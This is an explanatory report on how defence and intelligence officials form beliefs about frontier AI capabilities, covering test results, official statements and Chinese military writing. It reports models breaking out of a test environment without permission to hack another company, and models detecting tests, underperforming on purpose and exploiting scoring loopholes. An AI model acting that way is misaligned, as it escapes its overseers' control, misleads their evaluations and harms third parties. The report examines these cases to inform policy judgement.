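# How defence and intelligence leaders form beliefs about AI capabilities when experts disagree

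## Who the officials are and what they have to judge

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, defend computer networks, plan operations and, in some weapons, pick out targets. Their leaders are rarely AI specialists, but they have to decide which systems to buy, how far to rely on them and what to fear from rivals' systems. The specialists who advise them disagree about what today's systems can do, and even more about what comes next.

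Much of the disagreement concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, translate an intercepted message and summarise a report, whereas older military AI did a single job, such as recognising vehicles in photographs. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, so a government that wants to understand one starts as an outsider. Mitre, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee as a vice president of the research organisation RAND, counted this among the main challenges (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025).

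### Who decides what

The officials are defence ministers and their deputies, senior military officers, the heads of intelligence agencies, and the national security staff who work directly for a president or prime minister. The group is wider in the United States. President Donald Trump addressed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his June order on AI in national security, to fifteen officials. They include the Secretary of War (the current title of the defence secretary), the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the CIA and the national security adviser, as well as the secretaries of the Treasury and of Energy and the director of the budget office.

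Ministers and their deputies control budgets and contracts, and are mainly responsible for buying. Trump's memorandum commits them to adopting the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also directs the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

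Senior officers decide on fielding, which means giving a system to units that will depend on it. They choose which units get it, on which networks, and at what points a person must approve what it does. Ministers set the outer limits on these decisions, and the Secretary of War now has to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Intelligence chiefs warn leaders about what a rival's AI can do and may soon do, usually from fragmentary evidence. National security staff combine these judgements and advise on restrictions, such as who may obtain a powerful model or the chips to train one.

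All of these officials work to deadlines. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a series of timed tasks in the memorandum and a shift from cautious governance towards fast adoption. Officials on that timetable have to decide before the experts agree.

### Five beliefs about one model

Talk about AI among officials often runs together five beliefs that call for different evidence. A model that finds flaws in software makes them easy to pull apart. Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Somebody who calls it a superweapon, or hype, may be answering any of these questions:

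- What can the model do in a test?
- Will it work inside a military or intelligence system?
- What does a rival have?
- What will models like it do in some years?
- How likely is serious harm?

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete exercises of that level before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It failed on another simulated network, which centred on the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the testers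 learned little about its ability to attack the industrial computers.

Statements like these are capability claims: they concern what a system can do now, under stated test conditions. The conditions carry much of the meaning. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it a way into the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model paid no price for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. An official who said in April that the model could take over a simulated company network without human help was right. If he added that it could therefore get into a defence ministry's network, he had left the evidence behind. (He might have turned out right about that too, but the test had no bearing on it.)

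Capability claims also go out of date quickly. By mid-May, a newer version had finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, as the journalist Kumail Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Later models have gone further.

Suppose a navy wants such a model to find the flaws in its own ships' software before an enemy does. To say this will succeed is to make an integration claim, a claim that a capability will work inside real military or intelligence systems. The model would have to run on a classified network with no link to its maker, and read code that contractors wrote decades ago. Crews would have to sort real flaws from false alarms and make repairs without putting a ship out of action. An admiral who is right about every test score can still misjudge whether all this will happen. The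 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not by themselves reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Test and evaluation is meant to narrow that gap by measuring what a system does, and how reliably, before anyone relies on it. For the navy, it would include trials with the real equipment and crew. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed US national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). One respondent thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

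Officials who judge their own country's model correctly still have to work out what rivals have. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back from general release does not show that hostile states lack a similar model, because a state can train its own or steal a copy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2026 Stanford AI Index that China's frontier models trailed those of the United States by roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. But comparisons of public scores leave out any models that a security service keeps secret. They also leave out how well a rival uses the models it has. A rival navy, for example, also has to work with old code and overworked crews.

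Forecasts can fail even when the view of the present is correct. An official who said in early 2025 that AI could not do expert-level hacking would have been right, according to the institute's results, but wrong to plan on that still being true in the spring of 2026. Longer forecasts also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level ability across all domains, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI well beyond human ability across all domains. Mitre gave the senators a hypothetical of this sort, asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. How much money and staff time the government should put into answering him depends on how likely such an announcement is and how soon it could come.

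Officials need all of this and more to judge harm. The flaw-finding model can help attackers exploit flaws or help defenders repair them, and an official who judges its skill correctly may still misjudge which will happen faster. Mitre listed five kinds of harm: a sudden decisive weapon, such as a crippling first cyber strike; a broader shift in the balance of power; help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons; an AI that acts as an independent player in the world; and instability from the race to build AGI.

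An AI that becomes an independent player is a case of loss of control, which means AI operating outside human control, whether this happens suddenly or as oversight gradually erodes. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Active loss of control requires three conditions at once: the AI has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people deploy it where it has the access to do damage. Skill at breaking into computers adds to an AI's capabilities but is not evidence that it tends to use them against human control.

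### Why two officials disagree

A deputy defence minister and a general who must advise on the same flaw-finding model may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Suppose the deputy minister has read the April results, in which the model failed on the industrial network, and the general has read the May results, in which a newer version succeeded. They can settle the matter by exchanging papers, unless secrecy forbids it. An intelligence chief, for example, may know of a rival's programme from a source she cannot reveal to either of them.

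Some disagreements that look factual come from differing definitions. Suppose the deputy minister says the model can break into defended networks and the general denies it. If the deputy minister uses "defended" to mean that the software is up to date, and the general uses it to mean that a team watches the network round the clock, they may agree on every fact. The term AGI can cause the same confusion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents about human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, whereas Bengio and colleagues require performance at or above the human level on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system with a few stubborn weaknesses could meet the second definition but not the first. Some of the surveyed practitioners would drop the term because they believe companies bend its meaning to attract investment.

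The two officials may agree on the scores and on what the words mean, and still disagree about the future. The deputy minister expects capabilities to keep climbing at their recent rate, while the general expects them to level off for lack of data or electricity. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues treated both outcomes as plausible up to 2030, along with a dramatic acceleration if AI speeds up AI research. Another test of today's model cannot show which official is right, but they can write down dated predictions and see later whose came true.

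Values can divide them even when they agree on the odds. Suppose both see a 5% chance that releasing the model widely would lead within a year to an attack that cuts off a city's power. The general finds this risk intolerable, but the deputy minister accepts it because the release would also let thousands of hospitals and utilities repair their software. Further testing might change the 5%, but it would not settle how much risk is worth taking. Practitioners disagree widely about that. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept ranged from under 1% to 20% or more. Officials also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Two officials with the same information can reasonably disagree about which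 mistake is worse.

Real disputes mix these causes. Bengio and colleagues trace expert disagreement about loss of control to differing views of future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The dispute is therefore largely about forecasts, and officials are unlikely to make much progress on it by comparing this month's test scores.

### Jervis on perception

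Scholars of international politics have long argued that states act on what their leaders perceive. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1976) distinguished the world as leaders see it, which guides their choice of policy, from the world as it is, which determines whether the policy works. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend the argument to AI, holding that decision-makers' beliefs about the technology matter as much as the reality, because a leader who misjudges AI may rely on it too heavily in one field and dismiss it in another.

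Jervis was more cautious than this borrowing suggests. He treated whether perceptions matter as an empirical question, since leaders with different beliefs might act the same way under the same pressure. In Arnold Wolfers's example, people in a burning house run for the exits, and we can explain why without studying what each of them thinks. Jervis doubted that states often face such strong pressure, because if they did, leaders would not hesitate and governments would not argue among themselves.

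His caution applies to AI. Rivalry with China might push any US government to buy frontier models quickly. If so, officials' beliefs about the models would explain little more than the details of the purchase. The 2026 memorandum is some evidence against this, because it replaced a more cautious one that President Biden had signed in 2024, under the same rivalry. But both the president and the models had changed by then, so the change of policy cannot show how much beliefs about capability mattered.

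An earlier argument about how leaders handle evidence carries over more securely. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and their confidence is high. He cited an experiment in which people were slower to recognise playing cards with the suit colours reversed, and sometimes took them for normal cards. AI test results are similarly open to interpretation. If three of ten attempts on the simulated company network succeed, officials will remember the failures if they expect hype and the successes if they are alarmed.

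Jervis thought this could be rational, since nobody can rebuild a theory around every stray fact, but he believed leaders more often err by clinging to a view than by dropping it too soon. He also did not think that being right proved a leader had an open mind. In his account, Churchill was right about the Nazis but fitted each of their actions to his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did.

The comparison is limited because an adversary has intentions and may lie about them, and its conduct depends partly on what it believes about its opponent. Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, as Jervis recounts in *Deterrence and Perception*, but many of them expected a limited war and then a settlement. They could not test that expectation by repeating the attack. Testers can do something similar with a model by running it again, changing the network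 or adding defenders, and seeing what difference it makes. This helps officials judge what a model can do and, with more work, whether it will serve in a military system. It does not help them judge a rival government that hides its best systems or exaggerates them, or a model that does not exist yet.

Even direct testing of a model can give misleading results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their use. Models also find loopholes that earn points without doing the task. A tester therefore has to allow for misleading behaviour, somewhat as an analyst does with a foreign government. But the tester can rerun the model under new conditions and can often read the intermediate steps it writes before answering.

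Practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the US government lacks the independent capacity to check AI systems before relying on them, so officials have to take many capability claims on trust.

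## Official positions on AI, from catastrophic to dismissive

Officials have publicly defended four broad positions on AI. Some fear that humans will lose control of it, and others fear that a rival will turn it into a decisive weapon first. Some think the hard part is getting armed forces to use the AI that already exists, and others regard talk of AGI as hype. An official can hold more than one of these views because they are partly about different questions. David Sacks, who ran AI policy in the White House, dismissed fears about runaway AI and still wanted the United States to win the AI race.

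### AI may escape human control

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 that his service needed to look into "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may evade human oversight and control, according to the House of Lords Library. The Independent reported that he said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and acknowledged the risk of scaremongering, but said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

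His reasoning is roughly that future AI systems may act on their own and evade the people supervising them, and that this could do enough damage to matter to national security. He thinks a security service should study such threats before they arrive, so MI5 has already started studying them.

Sceptics have a weaker case than they did in 2025 for saying that AI systems evade their supervisors only in theory. The House of Lords Library describes the routes to loss of control as theoretical, and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. But on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into another company. By August, many scenarios that had been hypothetical a year earlier had begun to happen, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI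 dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Still, this escape was not the nearly irreversible kind of loss of control that most concerns Bengio and colleagues.

Another objection is that MI5 cannot study every threat that it would be reckless to ignore. McCallum gave no probability for rogue AI, so nobody can use his speech to weigh it against, say, Russian sabotage. But he asked only for preparatory work, which costs little and is worth doing even if the danger is remote. He did not use the speech to argue for cancelling a weapons programme, which would need a stronger case.

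In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall called AGI "perhaps the defining challenge of our era" and said it matters more than competition with China. One objection is that a country that puts safety ahead of rivalry may lose to one that does not. A defender of Beall's view could reply that an AI nobody controls endangers whoever builds it, so building it first gains little. That reply works only if losing control is fairly likely, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

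### AI as a decisive weapon

CIA Director John Ratcliffe made the starkest comparison on 30 June 2026, in remarks to an audience from government and the technology industry. He said that he had discussed frontier models with many of the president's advisers, and that it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

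Ratcliffe tied this to rivalry with adversaries who, he said, are working to steal American advances, and argued that the nation that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future". In his view, there is no risk-free way to use AI, so the CIA cannot wait for one and has to move fast, take "smart risks" and correct its course as it goes. He also said he could not predict how fast or how far AI would advance, so the nuclear comparison depends on what models can already do. He offered no test result or incident to support it. His only battlefield example was the drone war in Ukraine, but cheap drones are a different technology from frontier models.

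The New York Times report notes limits to the analogy. Only governments held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, and the basic technology has changed little in 80 years, whereas private companies build AI, sell it widely and often update it weekly. Ratcliffe could fairly reply that he was comparing capabilities, not ownership, but AI's capabilities are also less certain. A nuclear weapon destroys a city with near certainty, while the AI Security Institute could not say in April whether Mythos Preview could get into a well-defended network. Ratcliffe may know more than the public does. The Times report also describes tests of Mythos's potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks, and quotes a recently departed senior official who thought giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

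Even if the comparison holds, coming second need not be a disaster. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima and later built a deterrent that the United States had to respect. The best reply is that a lead in hacking can be used in a way that a lead in bombs mostly could not. Whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws can repair its own software, or plant hidden access in an opponent's, before the opponent has the same tool. The report puts China perhaps six months or less behind in models, though probably years behind in making advanced chips. So Ratcliffe's case depends a good deal on what the armed forces and agencies can do in about six months.

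Nuclear rivalry also produced arms control, which Ratcliffe did not mention. The Times reports that some Chinese officials have privately discussed limits on AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, says China appears more interested in discussing AI than it has ever been in discussing nuclear arms or missile defence.

### Adoption matters more than the best model

Richard Danzig, who was Navy secretary under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, thinks a lead in AI is real but short-lived. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that AI will change society about as much as market economies did, but perhaps in less than a decade rather than two centuries. He calls AI "spiky" because it improves quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, so he doubts that AGI will arrive all at once and make everything else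 irrelevant. He thinks a country's gains depend on how well its institutions absorb the technology, and that America's defence institutions absorb it badly. Too few senior people understand AI in depth, each armed service favours its own domain, and no service exists for cyber. The services also face less pressure to adapt than companies do, because no competitor can replace them. He concludes that the Pentagon should build expertise now rather than wait for the future to become clearer.

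Danzig has seen that kind of deferral before. In the 1990s, when he wanted some troops vaccinated against anthrax, members of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, helped Danzig by telling them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

His co-host that day, Teddy Collins, had helped write President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and had more often seen the opposite problem. Officials across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies told him that AI was a very big deal, then proposed using it to speed up one well-defined process by 30% over 18 months. If that is typical, advice to concentrate on the present could make officials even more timid. Danzig replied that this timidity was part of the same failure, since people tend to use a new technology to do their old work better. He recalled that his law firm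 had greeted the personal computer as a good word processor. His reply is convincing about timidity, but it is less help to an official who must decide how many of ten AI specialists should work on this year's systems and how many on something much stranger.

It is also unclear how reassuring spikiness should be. A newer version of Mythos Preview got through the simulated industrial network about a month after the first version had failed to. A weakness that officials plan around may therefore disappear before they sign a contract. Danzig could accept this without changing his argument much, because he also thinks that officials should plan for AI month by month or year by year.

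Some evidence suggests that adoption is the bottleneck. By Ratcliffe's account, before he took over, the CIA needed up to 24 months to buy new technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to check its security. He says it has since made nearly 400 purchases in six months. That suggests determined leaders can speed up buying, although the number of purchases doesn't show whether anyone uses them well. A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but putting a model on a network is the easy part of adoption.

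Field results are mixed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and select targets, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Much else about targeting changed after 2003, so the reduction is not all due to AI. In US Air Force trials, officials were enthusiastic about the results, but the software still proposed some bad or nonsensical options that people had to catch (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

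### AGI as hype or distraction

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to 9 August 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full.

According to Sacks, the "doomers" expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said instead that the top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. He also said that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives, and that people had to prompt it heavily and check its output. He concluded that apocalyptic talk was overblown and that close competition among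 five American companies was good for the country, but he added that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change".

Close competition is evidence only against the fear that a single company's AI will pull far ahead of the rest. Sacks's view on that has held up fairly well, given that US experts still put China only about six months behind. But he also treated close competition as evidence against doom in general, which it is not. If five companies can build a model that breaks into power grids, the attack can come from any of them or from their customers. And in August 2025, the fact that companies kept overtaking each other could show only that no take-off had happened yet. Sacks's caveat allows for this, but a forecast that might change at any time is a weak basis for declaring the other side wrong.

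His remark about objectives is less reassuring after the breakouts of 2026, when OpenAI models chose to hack another company as a step in a task that people had given them. A defender of the remark could say that the models had not set their own objectives. That may be right, but security officials also have to worry about the steps a model chooses to complete its task.

Sacks held his position while in office. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In January 2026 he argued that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). He left the administration later that year. In September, after Mythos and the breakouts, he still said in an interview, "I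 think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

A milder version of the view appears in *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (The Center Square, 30 July 2025), a commentary that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also posted. It praises the White House's AI Action Plan for never mentioning AGI. It argues that AGI has no clear definition and that AI companies encourage the belief that it is imminent, which brings them users, data and revenue. It concludes that policy should deal with the careful, evidence-based use of AI. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), is also suspicious of the excitement about AGI and finds definitions of it "all over the map".

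The complaint about definitions is sound, but it is a reason to replace "AGI" with a more exact term. "A model that can take over a defended network without help" is clear enough to plan for, and still frightening. The complaint about motives is weaker than it seems. Companies do profit from attention, just as venture capitalists profit from light regulation, but either may still be right. The point about priorities holds up better, since officials who argue about AGI may neglect existing systems. Danzig would agree with that. A year after posting the commentary, the same think tank published a piece by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan urging Washington not to ignore the "warning shot" from OpenAI's models. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because Scanlon and Egan didn't write the earlier commentary and were responding to an actual event.

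### The US threat assessment of March 2026

An official assessment is meant to give an institution's judgement, and usually some of its evidence, whereas a speech gives the speaker's own views. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), made up of the CIA, the NSA and the other American intelligence agencies, published its *Annual Threat Assessment* in March. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026), in *Opening Statement As Delivered*, told a House committee that the assessment did not represent her personal views.

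The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and say the most capable competitor is China, which aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. They report that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. They say it could also help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They consider it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines. A reader could find support in the assessment for the views of McCallum, Ratcliffe or Danzig. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, for example, starts from the assessment and argues that the military that adopts AI fastest will win.

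Intelligence agencies normally express doubt in estimative language, meaning standard words such as "likely" that they tie to ranges of probability. They use it throughout the rest of the assessment. They judge that Beijing "probably" will keep seeking unification with Taiwan short of conflict in 2026, and that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. They also project that the number of missiles that can strike the United States will rise from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI section contains no such probability words. It states that AI's impact "will increase during the coming years" and that AI "has the potential" for the more alarming uses, so a reader cannot tell how likely the agencies think AI-designed weapons are.

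They also name no model, test or incident in that section, and they do not mention AI at all in the sections on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. They could have cited the extortion campaign that Gabbard described at the Senate hearing on the assessment. The previous August, the perpetrators had used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Defense One also reports that election interference and AI-made disinformation, which intelligence chiefs discussed at length in 2024, have nearly disappeared from the assessment, and that the administration had meanwhile dismantled efforts to counter misinformation. Politics is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the change.

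Mark Montgomery (2026), a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thought the technology section was sound but complained that the agencies hedged elsewhere, for example on specific current cyber operations. On AI, the agencies had nearly the opposite problem, hedging too little to be informative.

In fairness to the agencies, they were looking mainly at the next year and used information available by 14 March, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They also offered policymakers more in a classified setting, so the public version may understate what they know. Still, Ratcliffe's agency helped prepare a document that leaves AI out of its cyber section, and by the end of June he was talking about digital nuclear weapons. New models, secret evidence or a speaker's preference for strong language could explain the difference.

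### The British defence letter

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter of 10 June 2026 to everyone in British defence from Defence Secretary John Healey, the chief of the defence staff and three other senior leaders. They wrote that AI models have gone in a few years from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence", with capabilities "now doubling every four months". They added that some people predict that by the end of 2027 AI will finish in hours tasks that would take software engineers weeks.

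Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, but the leaders do not say what is doubling. It could be the length of the jobs that a model can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The remark about software engineers suggests that the leaders had something like this in mind. On that measure, if models could manage a one-day job in June 2026, they would manage an eight-day job a year later. A success rate could not grow eightfold, because Mythos Preview already succeeded on most of the AI Security Institute's expert exercises and no score can go above 100%. If the leaders did mean job length, the figure describes tasks that somebody has set and timed, most likely in software, and does not measure how well AI can plan an operation or read an enemy's intentions. "PhD-level intelligence" has a similar problem. A doctorate is awarded for original research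 in one field, and a model can beat people with doctorates on exam questions without being able to do their jobs.

The leaders state both claims as fact and cite no source. They hedge only the forecast about software, which they attribute to an unnamed "some". They cite Ukraine's experience as battlefield evidence but give no details. They warn that Britain "will lose its operational advantage" if it fails to adopt AI faster than its adversaries. They do not mention that AI makes mistakes, or discuss loss of control.

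The letter aims to move staff "away from scepticism and occasional use" of AI, and managers rarely include error rates in such messages. The ministry promises, in an attached list of actions, a rolling assessment of adversaries' AI, a regular brief on what frontier models can do, and work with the AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any model quickly. These would supply the evidence that the opening paragraph lacks. For now, the confident sentence about doubling has gone to the whole department, and officials further down may well repeat it.

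### The Five Eyes warning

Twelve days later, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning. The chiefs of six agencies, two of them American, signed it. The Australian copy is titled *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026), and the NSA published the same text as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

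The chiefs' central claim is that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", fundamentally transforming both attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They do not say who anticipates this, what the industry expects, or how likely they think it is, and "months" could mean three or twenty. Near the end they make a much safer claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", which anyone who had followed the tests of Mythos that spring would have accepted.

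The Five Eyes chiefs name no model, set no deadline and do not predict general availability. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* nevertheless reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models to become broadly available within the year. That is a reasonable guess at what the chiefs meant, and much easier to test than their own statement. CyberScoop also noted that the chiefs cite no classified sources.

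The chiefs present no evidence for their claims. They write that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster", but describe no attack. They expect AI to improve defence "over time" while it speeds up threats. This implies that attackers will gain first, but the chiefs do not explain why or how long the advantage would last.

All this matters less because the chiefs' advice does not depend on it. They tell organisations to cut unnecessary connections, install security updates sooner, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access and rehearse for a break-in. They say these steps "are not new". A company that follows them will be better off even if the models disappoint, so the chiefs did not need to prove much to justify them. A government would need much more evidence to restrict a model on the basis of the same warning.

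### What Chinese defence writers say

Arguments about coming second to China in AI depend heavily on assumptions about China. Chinese military officers and defence engineers write a great deal about AI, and researchers who read this work in Chinese find both ambition and doubt.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is pursuing "intelligentization", meaning warfare built around AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that this is a top priority for Xi Jinping, and that the PLA's most ambitious long-term goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. They identify integration as the key to that goal, so Danzig's concern has a Chinese counterpart. The PLA's requests for proposals reflect similar ambitions. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of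 them from 2023 and 2024, covering command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Such requests are good evidence of what an army wants but poor evidence of what it has, because an army can ask for a system that nobody knows how to build.

Two studies by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) show two sides of Chinese expert opinion in journals. The first found experts forecasting military gains from AI, including better detection, in 58 articles from 2016 to 2020. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which officers, engineers and academics discussed what was holding China back in developing and fielding military AI. Both sets of articles are older than today's frontier models, so they are a better guide to China's institutional troubles than to its current technology.

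More recent work suggests that some of these problems remain. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from an Indian research centre, describes a gap between what the PLA expects and what it has demonstrated. PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for their lack of combat experience. This view may hide weaknesses in training and in getting the services to fight together.

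The Chinese military's official position on AI in command is cautious. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025) reported a Chinese military warning that AI should guide human decisions on the battlefield, not replace them, partly because it lacks self-awareness. A War on the Rocks study of the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the military's official newspaper, repeatedly found the same position, on the ground that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. The study acknowledges that nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, so the articles show what the institution endorses but not what officers privately believe. Some sources lean towards optimism instead. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how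 well they work.

Whether China is racing for AGI is disputed, partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", according to the commentary with *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. In the same commentary's account, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge in 2025 found little evidence of a top-down AGI effort, and Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar view in February 2026 because Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI. The translated article shows that military writers, at least, do discuss AGI and war. Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that he had no view into China's defence sector, which Ratcliffe would most need to know about.

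## Judging technical claims that officials cannot check themselves

A defence minister who hears that a new model can break into hardened networks cannot test the claim herself, because she lacks the skill, the time and usually access to the model. She has to rely on what other people tell her, so she needs to know how they came by the claim and what they may have left out.

### How a claim reaches an official

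The company that built a model is often the first to brief an official on it. Its staff know about the training, the failures and the unreleased versions, so nobody else can tell the official as much, but they also choose what to show. OpenAI, for example, describes its model GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned" than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own reported results from a new suite of evaluations. An official who repeats this claim is relying on the company's account of its own product. US practitioners complained about this kind of dependence to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

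A company can mislead an official with accurate numbers. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by noze on an Italian website, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The model may have been trained on the older flaws, or the newer ones may simply be harder. Either way, the 100% mostly shows that the old test had become too easy. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data.

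Companies also bring in outside testers. The security firm Irregular, for example, worked with OpenAI on an evaluation that used 226 hacking challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because Irregular has its own reputation to protect. But a tester that needs a company's cooperation has some reason to keep the company happy.

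Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have nothing to sell. They can run a model many times and publish the test conditions. But they still need companies to supply models before release, and they can only report on what they know how to test. Simulating a computer network is easier than simulating a war, so officials will hear more about hacking than about military strategy.

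A classified trial can come closer to answering an official's question. A ministry can run the model on its own software, or an intelligence agency can try it against a copy of a rival's network. But few people are allowed to read the results. The unit that ran the trial may badly want the system, or want to be rid of it, and outside specialists cannot check the unit's work for mistakes. The result may be only one line in a briefing by the time it reaches the minister, and she cannot ask an outside expert to explain it.

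An official can ask her advisers, who include chief scientists and members of advisory boards. A good adviser will tell her what a briefing left out. But advisers get asked about things outside their field, and many have ties to the industry. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes policy leaders deferring to an expert community in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers overlap. It gives the example of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. In May 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning of catastrophic risk from AI. Guterres responded within two weeks with proposals for global governance, and spoke of "scientists and experts" as if they all agreed, although they did not.

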